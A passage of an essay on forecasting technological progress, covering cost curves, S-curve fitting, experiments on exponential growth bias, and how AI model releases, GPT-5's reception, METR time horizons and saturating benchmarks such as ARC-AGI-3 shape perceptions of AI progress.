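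Costs have levelled off too, at least for now. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* cites International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figures for the average cost of solar electricity, which was $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, up from $43 in 2024. SolarQuarter (2026) reports that IRENA expects installation costs to fall by about another 40% between 2026 and 2035, or 5–6% a year, which is roughly half the long-run rate.

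Solar power may therefore become a test of the two rules. The IEA expects 632 gigawatts of new capacity in 2030, almost exactly as much as in 2025. If yearly additions stay flat, Wright's law implies that costs will fall more slowly, while Moore's law implies that they will keep falling at the same percentage rate.

### Nuclear power, where the growth ended

In the 1970s nuclear power was expanding about as fast as solar, wind and batteries have in recent decades, but then its output reached a plateau. There was no obvious equivalent of the physical limits that ended Dennard scaling, though rising costs were a warning sign. Solar became cheaper as it spread, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled. Extrapolating those costs would not have predicted cheap nuclear power. Someone who looked only at the growth in output could easily have expected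 it to continue.

Many experts were too optimistic about nuclear costs. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (2021) found that in the decade before it appeared, forecasters expected nuclear costs to fall more than they did and offshore wind costs to fall less than they did. So the solar errors do not show that experts are always too pessimistic about technology. But the forecasts for both solar and American nuclear power departed from each technology's own cost record.

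### Where an S-curve levels off

An even older extrapolation shows how extreme a forecast can become when it assumes no upper limit. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and based a general "Law of Acceleration" on it. He expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025).

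Adams's critics could have been certain that coal output would level off without having any idea when. Sandberg and colleagues proved the general point with specially constructed curves, but ordinary logistic curves have almost the same problem. For example, consider one logistic curve that starts at 0.995, with an initial growth rate of 0.353 and a ceiling of 1,000, and another that starts at 1, with an initial growth rate of 0.350 and a ceiling of 10,000.

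| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.78 | 5.75 |
| 10 | 32.9 | 33.0 |
| 20 | 537 | 988 |
| 30 | 975 | 7,841 |
| 40 | 999 | 9,918 |

For the first ten years, the two logistic curves differ by less than 1%, well within the measurement error of most real data. By year 40, one is about ten times the other. In year ten, the term that slows growth in the logistic equation, 1 − y/L, is still 0.967 for the lower curve and 0.997 for the higher one, so it has hardly slowed either. A tiny change in the assumed growth rate hides the difference.

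When the data are noisy, estimates of an S-curve's ceiling are uncertain and usually too low. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, generated 10,000 artificial S-curves, cut each off at 5% of its ceiling and fitted a curve to the data up to that point. Even with the right fitting method for the type of noise, the median estimate of the ceiling was only 0.4 times the true value. With a more common method, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value. The downward bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve, but the estimated growth rate was about right throughout.

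*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* had already reported a similar pattern in real data, where the fitted ceiling is often close to the total number of people who had adopted the product by the last period observed. A fitted curve can thus put the slowdown near the present because the data stop there. This is a reason for caution about the estimate by Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, that the current AI wave grew fastest around 2024.

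Data from other technologies can supply some of the missing information. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves had very similar shapes. Using this similarity as a starting assumption, they could typically forecast a technology's spread decades ahead to within a factor of two, even when it had reached only 5% of its ceiling.

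That is a large improvement on fitting each curve alone, but the ranges for individual technologies can still be very wide. For solar in 2050, the middle estimate is about 85 petawatt-hours a year, similar to all the useful energy people consume today. The 90% range runs from 18 to 290, a factor of 16. The version in Wagenvoort's thesis, from earlier the same year, had a range of 13 to 470.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but argues that a steeper one always succeeds it, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Chip makers did manage a long run of such successions, but they needed shared roadmaps and ever-larger research budgets to do it. It is also impossible to predict from past successions alone when the next will arrive.

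### Which technologies end up in the data

The hindcasting results come from technologies with good records, which are not a random sample. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find on technologies with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, so a product that failed after three years could not qualify. Forecasters who predict a new product's sales by comparing it with older ones face the same problem, and *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) lists missing data on unsuccessful products among the known weaknesses of that approach.

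Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, which removed nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn, among others. They applied this test to each complete record, including the years they then used to test the hindcasts, so a forecaster in 1980 would not have known which technologies would pass. The results therefore measure the method's errors only for technologies that kept improving, and probably make it look somewhat better than it would have been in practice. The 120 S-curves have a similar limitation, because the researchers included only technologies that had completed their curves and removed the data on any later decline.

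Nagy and colleagues quote Bill Gates's view that exponential improvement is "rare" and that computing has misled people about it, but they disagree because everything in their data behaved roughly like computing at a slower pace. Way and colleagues, who also include Farmer, later wrote that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed about the same. Carbon capture, for example, has been in commercial use for 50 years without getting cheaper. By Way and colleagues' account, Gates was closer to the truth about technologies in general, though Nagy and colleagues were right about the ones that keep improving.

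The tests support extending a technology's cost trend, with a wide range around it, if the cost has already been falling for a decade or more. They provide no reason to expect a steady decline for a new technology with no such record.

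## Why people underestimate compound growth

People who extend an exponential trend in their heads usually arrive at far too low a number. This tendency to underestimate compound growth is called *exponential growth bias*, and it is an error in calculation whether or not the trend continues. Psychologists have studied it since 1975, when Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked students to forecast pollution.

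### The pollution index

Wagenaar and Sagaria gave students a pollution index for five consecutive years, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate of the index five years later. The numbers are rounded powers of e (2.718), so each is about 2.7 times the one before, and five more years of this growth bring the index to 22,026. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it, or about 2,200. Someone who added 93 a year, the most recent increase, would have answered 613.

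In the model that Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted to the answers, people do multiply, but by too small a number. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), set it out. If the quantity really follows

y = e^(bx)

where x is the year and b sets the pace of growth, people answer as if each year multiplied it by

α × e^(βb)

Here β is the fraction of the true exponent that a person takes into account, and α is a general willingness to name large numbers, whatever the growth rate. Both would equal 1 for a perfect forecaster. For most participants, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. Participants varied a good deal in α.

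For the pollution index, b is 1, so the true yearly multiplier is e, or 2.72. A person with β = 0.2 and α = 1 uses e^0.2, or 1.22, and forecasts that the index will rise from 148 to 403 in five years. If the same person sees a graph, β is 0.04 and the forecast is only 181. Raising α to 1.4 lifts the forecast of 403 to about 2,200, but someone with a high α would also forecast large numbers for an index that was barely growing.

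Because β is low, people hardly distinguish fast growth from very fast growth. In five years, the index would grow 12-fold at b = 0.5 and 148-fold at b = 1. A person with β = 0.2 and α = 1 would expect it to grow 1.6-fold and 2.7-fold, respectively.

### More data, worse forecasts

People might underestimate compound growth because they misread the growth rate, or because they read it correctly and then multiply wrongly. Asking them to forecast year by year, instead of going straight to the final year, separates the two explanations. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), report that people who forecast year by year used the same multiplier at every step, and that it was too small by as much as in direct forecasts. So the mistake comes when people first judge the growth rate from the numbers in front of them.

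The psychologist Gregory Jones proposed instead that people extend a polynomial, a formula that adds up powers of time such as x² and x³, rather than multiplying. If he is right, people who see more points should give higher forecasts, because a polynomial that has to pass through more points needs higher powers, which grow faster.

Wagenaar and Timmers tested this on 128 psychology students. Each student saw a series rise from the same first number to the same last one, but some saw three points along the way and others saw five or seven. For the series that runs from 3 to 148, the right forecast was about 8,100. The third column below comes from the curves Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the students' answers.

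| Points shown | Forecast from the simplest polynomial | Students' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | 780 |
| 5 | 2,625 | 440 |
| 7 | 4,035 | 320 |

Students made worse forecasts when they saw more data points. Wagenaar and Timmers favoured the explanation that people look at the first few differences between neighbouring numbers. In the three-point version (3, 20, 148), those differences are 17 and 128, while the seven-point version begins 3, 5, 10, with differences of 2 and 5. The students who saw three points had a stronger feeling that the answer would be large, but they had not understood the growth any better, since their β was no higher.

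The two researchers had seen the same effect without numbers in experiments with duckweed spreading over a pond. Duckweed suits the purpose because it looks harmless for so long. If it doubles every day and fills the pond on day 30, it covers less than 1% of the water on day 23.

Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, later argued that a polynomial fitted another researcher's inflation data better than the shrunken exponential did, so the mechanism remained in dispute. On either account, people's forecasts are too low. If the same effect holds for products, which none of these experiments tested, frequent releases would make rapid progress harder to notice because each release differs less from the last.

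### Shrinking numbers

People estimate exponential change much more accurately when the numbers fall. Timmers and Wagenaar illustrate this with the series 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which reaches 3 after five more years. The series changes at the same rate as the pollution index, but an answer of 3 is much easier to believe than one of 22,026.

They gave series of this kind to 35 students in Utrecht, with 30 seconds for each series. Among those who forecast a value, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter were essentially correct. A person with β = 0.6 and α = 1 would continue the series above to about 20, which is wrong by a factor of seven. The same person's forecast of 403 for the rising index would be wrong by a factor of 55. Students who had to say when the series would reach a given level did even better.

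In a second experiment, 27 students looked at charts with two curves that would both reach the edge at the same moment. One started slowly and sped up, as exponential growth does, and the other started fast and slowed down, as exponential decline does. The students expected the slowing curve to reach the edge first 67% of the time, and turning the charts upside down made almost no difference. The effect was strong for steep curves and absent for gentle ones.

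Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that people's forecasts of a falling series land in the right range because people have already seen most of the fall when they make the forecast, and the series can't go below zero. They hoped that presenting trends as falling series would help the public follow them. Inflation, for example, can be described by how many litres of petrol a dollar buys. Progress in computing can likewise be described by the falling price of a calculation instead of the rising number of calculations per dollar.

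### Is the low answer a mistake?

The pollution question is imperfect because its five numbers fit more than one formula. The right answer is 22,026 only if the index keeps growing exponentially, and the simplest polynomial through the same points gives 4,353. But two-thirds of the students gave answers below half of even that smaller figure, so their estimates were too low under either formula.

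A more serious objection is that people may have had no reason to expect pollution to rise by 172% a year for another five years. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, concede that most or all such phenomena have a limited capacity, and that a logistic curve may describe them better in the long run. A student who answered 2,000 may have been making a sensible guess about pollution. Wagenaar and Timmers addressed this in their later experiment by telling participants to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited", but the forecasts were still far too low.

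A bank deposit avoids both problems, because the rule is explicit and nothing interferes with it. In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, his doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, Meikle (2018) asked 455 Americans what $1 would grow to at a fixed yearly return. He showed them the first three years of growth and asked for their best guess without a calculator.

| Yearly return | $1 after 20 years | Guessed too low | $1 after 40 years | Guessed too low |
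|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | 80% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |

At 10% over 20 years, the split between low and high guesses was barely distinguishable from a coin toss. The median error was $3.73, exactly what someone would get by ignoring compounding and answering $3. Meikle concluded that accuracy falls as growth rates and horizons increase. He measured errors in dollars, which almost inevitably grow with the right answer, but the median error at 20 years also grew as a share of the right answer, from 55% at a 10% return to 99% at 50%.

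People make similar errors about things that matter to them. McKenzie and Liersch (2011), in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, found that most participants expected 40 years of retirement savings to grow in a straight line. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Although the outbreak was widely covered in the news, participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

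The 1975 finding that people underestimate compound growth therefore holds up, at least for fast growth over long periods. The size of the error is harder to generalize, because an index that nearly triples every year is an extreme case. Two-thirds of people gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value, but we can't infer much from that about how they would judge a quantity growing at 10% a year.

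### What reduces the bias

People don't realize how badly they estimate compound growth. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) found that participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy in an experiment that paid them for correct answers. The study separated arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual ones, such as not understanding compounding. The amount participants would pay for help with the arithmetic was almost unrelated to how much it would help them. Exponential growth bias occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of this research.

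The University of Kansas published an example of such an underestimate in 2024. *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* states that a penny doubled 64 times becomes more than $184 billion. The correct figure is $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

People underestimate compound growth much less when they are given a doubling time instead of a growth rate. Schonger and Sele found this by describing the same growth to one group in percentages and to another in doubling times. A question from their *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* shows the reason fairly clearly. It asks when a country with 974 infected people will reach a million if the number either "grows by 9% per day" or "doubles every 8 days". Going from 974 to a million takes ten doublings, so with the doubling time the answer is simply 10 × 8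 = 80 days. Working it out from the percentage takes logarithms, and someone who ignored compounding and added 9% of 974, or 88 cases, every day would answer 31 years.

Schonger and Sele also asked what would happen if growth slowed from a high rate to a low one. People vastly underestimated the difference, though less so when they saw doubling times. This matters for a technology whose progress slows. At the rates Flamm found for Intel's desktop processors, ten years would bring a 97-fold improvement at the late-1990s pace but less than a fivefold one at the pace after 2005.

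Breaking the calculation into steps can also help. Lammers and colleagues guided some participants through it step by step, which reduced the bias and raised support for social distancing. This seems to conflict with experiments from the 1970s, in which forecasting year by year didn't help at all. The difference may be that the 2020 participants knew the doubling time, according to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*. People in the earlier experiments had to work out the growth rate themselves, and if they got it wrong, calculating in steps wouldn't correct it.

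Logarithmic charts ought to help too, since they show an exponential trend as a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that participants extended straight-line trends precisely and almost without bias. But readers still have to convert the end of the line back into a number.

### What laypeople expected of AI

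Meikle wanted to know whether the bias makes people underestimate AI. On 19 September 2017 he asked 213 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, when computers or robots would be able to do twelve things, or when they had first done them. By his account, machines had already done four of the twelve:

| Task | Median answer | Year achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Beat a human in an image-matching contest | 2020 | 2015 |
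| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2030 | 2016 |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2020 | 2017 |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2020 | 2017 |

Depending on the task, between 5% and 15% of participants said machines would never do it. Some of the dates in the last column are debatable. For cancer, Meikle relied on a report that IBM's Watson system had matched doctors' choice of treatment in 99% of 1,000 cases, but choosing a treatment is a different skill from identifying the disease. The poker result was clear enough, because a program called Libratus had beaten four professionals over 20 days earlier that year.

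These answers show that people had not kept up with the news. They are not evidence that people underestimate compound growth, because knowing who won a poker tournament requires no extrapolation.

A second survey did ask about the future, and the result went against Meikle's prediction. He gave 388 laypeople questions from two earlier surveys of AI experts, expecting them to predict later dates than the experts had. One question was about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The other was about a computer passing the Turing test, in this case by passing for a human in an hour of typed conversation.

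| Milestone | Laypeople | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines, 50% chance | 2040 | 2045 |
| Human-level machines, 90% chance | 2055 | 2075 |
| Turing test, 50% chance | 2030 | 2040 |
| Turing test, 90% chance | 2050 | 2075 |

In every row, the laypeople gave the earlier date. The comparison is rough because the experts had answered between 2009 and 2013, and Meikle didn't have their individual responses, so he couldn't test whether the differences were statistically significant. The experts may also have been wrong. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that the public expects human-level AI later than specialists do, and it deserves as much weight as the survey about tasks already achieved.

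The two results don't look much like exponential growth bias. That bias should produce small errors about the near future and large ones about the distant future. Meikle's participants had beliefs about the present that were years out of date, yet they expected machines to match people in most professions by 2040.

Self-driving cars show that specialists can be the ones who overestimate progress. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, when such cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell thought probably not before 2025 or 2030, and considered himself more pessimistic than most experts. The median answer from 100 laypeople was 2055. At the end of 2026, people still drive the great majority of those miles.

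### Unwelcome conclusions

People may also resist a forecast because they dislike it. Psychologists call this tendency to reach the conclusion one prefers *motivated reasoning*. Meikle tested it by asking 802 participants how many times more intelligent humans are than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers improve each year. Meikle then calculated what each participant's answers implied for 50 years ahead. For example, if a participant answered that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent and computers improve by 50% a year, computers would end up about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants rated their agreement with that conclusion from 1 to 7. For half of them, every question compared computers with chimpanzees instead of humans.

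Average agreement was 4.29 in the human version and 4.54 in the chimpanzee version. Among the 318 people who chose growth of 50% a year or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. So people were somewhat less willing to accept the consequences of their own answers when humans were overtaken.

The effect is small, and pride may not fully explain it. Someone who already thinks computers are ahead of chimpanzees has less to accept. Participants could also reasonably see a figure like 600,000 and decide that the growth rate was a bad guess. "Times more intelligent" has no agreed unit, so they had nothing to check either answer against.

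Two further experiments varied the consequences attached to a forecast. In one, 639 people rated their agreement with forecasts such as robots doing most human tasks by 2060. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the plain forecasts, 3.66 when they came with a bad outcome such as mass unemployment, and 4.15 when they came with a good outcome. Motivated reasoning is the more likely explanation for the drop. Some people may have accepted the forecast about robots but doubted the unemployment, but if doubt about an added claim explained the lower score, adding a good outcome should have lowered agreement too.

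The other experiment, with 909 people, tested whether the two biases reinforce each other, so that people find fast growth especially hard to accept when it leads somewhere bad. Meikle found no significant sign of this. Participants agreed less with a forecast based on 50% growth than with one based on a fixed yearly increase, but it was reasonable to consider the fixed-increase forecast more likely, since it had machines taking over or assisting with essentially all jobs by 4516 rather than by 2055.

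Meikle and his colleague Bryan Bonner later published an article on the subject, *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024). The University of Kansas describes two of its experiments and reports that people reject the implications of rapid progress even when they predicted the growth rate themselves. That matches the chimpanzee experiment. But the sample question in the university's account, about AI equalling human intelligence in 20 years, appears in none of the dissertation's six studies, so the article seems to include other material. The account also leaves out the comparison with experts, which makes it more one-sided than the dissertation.

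### From a sum to a technology

The bank question most resembles technology when the quantity compounds at a known rate. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, it grows 41% a year and is multiplied by 1,024 in 20 years. At the nearest rates Meikle tested, 25% and 50%, between 80% and 98% of people guessed too low for growth over 20 years. Someone who had heard of Moore's law in 1975 and relied on intuition to predict the chips of 1995 would very probably have guessed too low as well.

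Most judgements about technology involve more than calculating compound growth. A forecaster also has to decide which quantity to follow and whether its growth will last. Meikle acknowledges, as a limitation of his study, that people can also use a calculator. The energy modellers who underestimated solar power had computers to do the compounding, and their forecasts were too low because of the limits they had added to their models.

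Exponential growth bias would lead people to underestimate the computing power available in 20 years. It wouldn't necessarily lead them to underestimate AI, because what computers can do may not grow at the same rate as computing power.

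## Judging progress by product releases

Much of the public discussion of AI follows product launches, and readers often judge how fast the field is moving by how much a new model differs from the last one. Comparing releases works well for many consumer goods, because the buyer is choosing between them.

### Where the intuition fits

The latest release matters a great deal in the mobile phone market. Jin, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems*, followed 3.6 million customers of a Northern European phone company from 2006 to 2014 as they moved between 885 handset models. People rarely keep two phones, so most purchases replaced an older handset. New models arrived at a steady rate, even as the market shifted from basic phones to smartphones. The rate at which people switched to a handset was inversely proportional to its age, so a model that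 had been out for a year gained customers at a twelfth of the rate of an equally popular and appealing one that had been out for a month.

Marketing researchers have a standard model of such a sequence, which comes from Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution*. It builds on Frank Bass's earlier model of a single product, in which people buy either on their own initiative or because others already have. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, write Bass's model as

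dF/dt = (1 − F) × (p + qF)

where F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought so far, p is the strength of independent buying and q is the strength of imitation. When imitation is much the stronger of the two, F follows an S-curve.

The Norton-Bass model adds later generations, each of which finds new buyers and also takes some from the generation before. With two generations, sales are

S1 = b1 × F(t1) × (1 − F(t2))

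S2 = F(t2) × (b2 + b1 × F(t1))

Here t1 and t2 are the times since each generation's launch, b1 is the potential demand for the first generation, and b2 is the extra demand that the second one creates. Suppose b1 is 100, b2 is 50, the first generation has reached 80% of its buyers and the second has reached 25%. On its own, the first generation would sell 80 units, but it loses a quarter of them to the second and sells 60. The second generation sells those 20 plus 12.5 to new buyers, or 32.5 in total.

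Norton and Bass fitted the model to part of their sales data and used it to project later shipments. The model doesn't separate owners who upgrade from people who skipped the old generation and started with the new one, a gap that *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* set out to fill. More importantly for judging progress, the equations don't measure how good a product is. A new generation could take every customer from the last one because it was slightly better, or just cheaper.

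A product's launch date also doesn't necessarily reflect when the technology was ready. Mahajan and Muller (1996), in *Timing, diffusion, and substitution of successive generations of technological innovations*, studied IBM's mainframe computers and concluded that a company should either launch a new generation as soon as it can or wait until the previous one has matured, depending on the market.

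AI companies also choose their own release dates and version numbers. The evidence that people judge AI progress by product cycles comes from what they wrote about particular launches, not from experiments that separate this intuition from other reactions, such as annoyance at a company's marketing. These written reactions can show how the mistake works, but not how common it is.

### How release dates change the size of a step

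Suppose that a technology improves steadily and doubles every year. The improvement from one release to the next is then 2 raised to the power of the gap in years:

| Time between releases | Improvement over the last release |
|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.10 times |
| 3 months | 1.19 times |
| 1 year | 2 times |
| 3 years | 8 times |

Twelve 19% improvements, one every three months, multiply to about the same eightfold gain as a single three-year step. But a reviewer who sees a 19% improvement four times a year is likely to be less impressed than one who waits three years and sees the whole gain at once. This differs from exponential growth bias, because a person can do the multiplication correctly and still misjudge the pace by ignoring how much time separates the two products.

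The time between one leading AI model and the next has shrunk a lot. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. No model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed 17 times, and that models held it for a median of about seven weeks. Something that doubles every year grows by about 10% in seven weeks. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, discussing AI test results in 2025, argued that progress had felt slower partly because releases were so frequent.

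Comparisons also go wrong when the two models serve different purposes. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, has pointed out that progress looks slower among quick, cheap models than among those that spend longer on each answer, so a fair comparison has to hold speed and cost constant. Version numbers don't help, because they don't measure any fixed quantity. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5's final training run took less computing power than GPT-4.5's, despite the higher version number.

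### The launch of GPT-5

GPT-5 is the best-documented case of people judging the whole field of AI by one release. In February 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be similar to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, as Tangermann recalls in *Evidence Grows That GPT-5 Is a Bit of a Dud*. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, almost 29 months after GPT-4.

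OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 went badly. The presentation had mislabelled charts and buggy demonstrations. The company withdrew its older models without warning, and the software meant to send each question to a suitable version of GPT-5 didn't work properly at first. Many users found the new model cold, and some quickly discovered that it miscounted the letters in "blueberry". OpenAI soon brought older models back for paying customers.

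Experienced users were underwhelmed too. The developer Kieran Klassen called GPT-5 very good but thought it seemed like something from a year earlier. Simon Willison, a software engineer who writes about AI, found it competent and "not a dramatic departure". Within weeks, the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", *New Scientist* wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown in AI progress, and the *New Yorker* considered what would happen if AI didn't get much better.

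The idea also reached Washington. Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" and that the leading models were clustering around similar results. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* connects this view to the government's decision to let Nvidia sell more chips to China. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, also thought the launch had misled officials, but he doubted that it had changed the chip policy, because the policy's supporters had wanted it for months.

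*New Scientist* did have supporting test results. Its reporter told Obsolete that GPT-4 had raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 44% to 86%, and that GPT-5 had added only a few points. On HumanEval, a programming test, the score rose from 0% to 67% with GPT-4 and to 93.4% with GPT-5. The gains shrank on both tests, but they had to, because a model that starts at 86% can gain at most 14 points.

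Counting failures on HumanEval makes the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 failed a third as many problems as GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed a fifth as many as GPT-4. On MMLU, the later improvement was smaller. GPT-4 made a quarter as many errors as GPT-3, and OpenAI's later o3 model, which scored 93%, made half as many as GPT-4. The best scores on both tests were close to the maximum, so these results couldn't settle whether progress had slowed.

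### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI compared the two leaps using tests that researchers cared about in each period, especially ones on which the earlier model had done poorly. It found dramatic improvements both times. Choosing tests this way captures what people at the time would have seen as progress, but it also favours large gains, since a model that does badly on a test has plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI acknowledged that the choice of tests was subjective and that a percentage point is harder to gain at some points on the scale than at others.

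A better comparison uses a measure with no upper limit. The research organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, timed on human experts, that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and that GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The second leap looks smaller until one allows for the time it took. The doubling time is the number of days divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the gain:

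GPT-3 to GPT-4: 1,020 / log2(36) = 1,020 / 5.17 = 197 days

GPT-4 to GPT-5: 877 / log2(25) = 877 / 4.64 = 189 days

So the pace was about the same, if anything slightly faster. If OpenAI had again waited 1,020 days, the second pace would have produced a 42-fold gain. *Obsolete* used similar figures and described a relative slowdown, although it noted that GPT-5 had arrived sooner.

The same arithmetic explains why GPT-5 disappointed people who had kept up with AI. They compared it with recent models such as o3, which OpenAI had released 113 days earlier, rather than with GPT-4, which few of them still used. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3 and 138 for GPT-5, a 1.5-fold gain, which is what a doubling every 190 to 200 days would produce in 113 days. The gain over o3 seemed trivial, but it was on the same trend as the 25-fold gain over GPT-4.

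At least one forecaster, Wildeford, had expected roughly this result. In *GPT-5*, he extended earlier trends to predict a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. He thought the name GPT-5 would have suited o1 better, since it was OpenAI's first model to work through problems at length before answering. Others nominated o3. If OpenAI had given either model the name, the leap would have looked different even though the technology was the same.

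The exact doubling times depend on which tasks METR uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated several models on a larger set of tasks and put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214. That is a 61-fold gain, or a doubling every 148 days. METR did not retest GPT-3, but combining its old estimate of nine seconds with the new one for GPT-4 gives a 23-fold gain and a doubling every 224 days. On these figures, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and took less time. The estimates are considerably uncertain, since METR's range for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, and most of the tasks involve software. But they do not support the claim that progress had stalled.

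### How test scores hide steady progress

Many AI tests report a score between 0% and 100%, and such a score can stay flat, leap and go flat again while the underlying ability improves at a constant pace. A logistic curve shows how:

score = 1 / (1 + 2^(−(t − t0)/T))

Here t0 is the date when the score reaches 50%, and T is the time in which the odds of success (successes divided by failures) double. This is the shape of an S-curve, but the ceiling belongs to the test instead of the technology. If the odds double every month and the score reaches 50% in month 8, the results are:

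| Month | Odds of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 256 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 6 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 12 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 16 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

The score rises by less than six points in the first four months, by 60 in the four months around the middle, and by less than six again in the last four. A person watching it would probably report a failure, then a breakthrough, then a plateau. Researchers call the flat stretch at the top *saturation*. The flat stretch at the bottom is just as uninformative. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids, treats scores below 5% as noise. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By December, the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

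Its successor went from bottom to top even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small puzzle games that come with no instructions, so that a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only those that at least two of them could finish. For each level that a model completes, the basic score is

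(moves a person needed / moves the model needed)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. To save money, the testers stop a model at five times the human number of moves, when finishing would earn only 4%. A model that finishes a level with far more moves than a person therefore scores almost the same as one that fails.

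In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. The next releases did no better, as the blogger ddxgz noted in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Then the scores took off:

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
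| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The summer figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score in November, and Faisal pointed out in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that this score required the adapted setup. The 70.3% is ARC Prize's figure as Mowshowitz quoted it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

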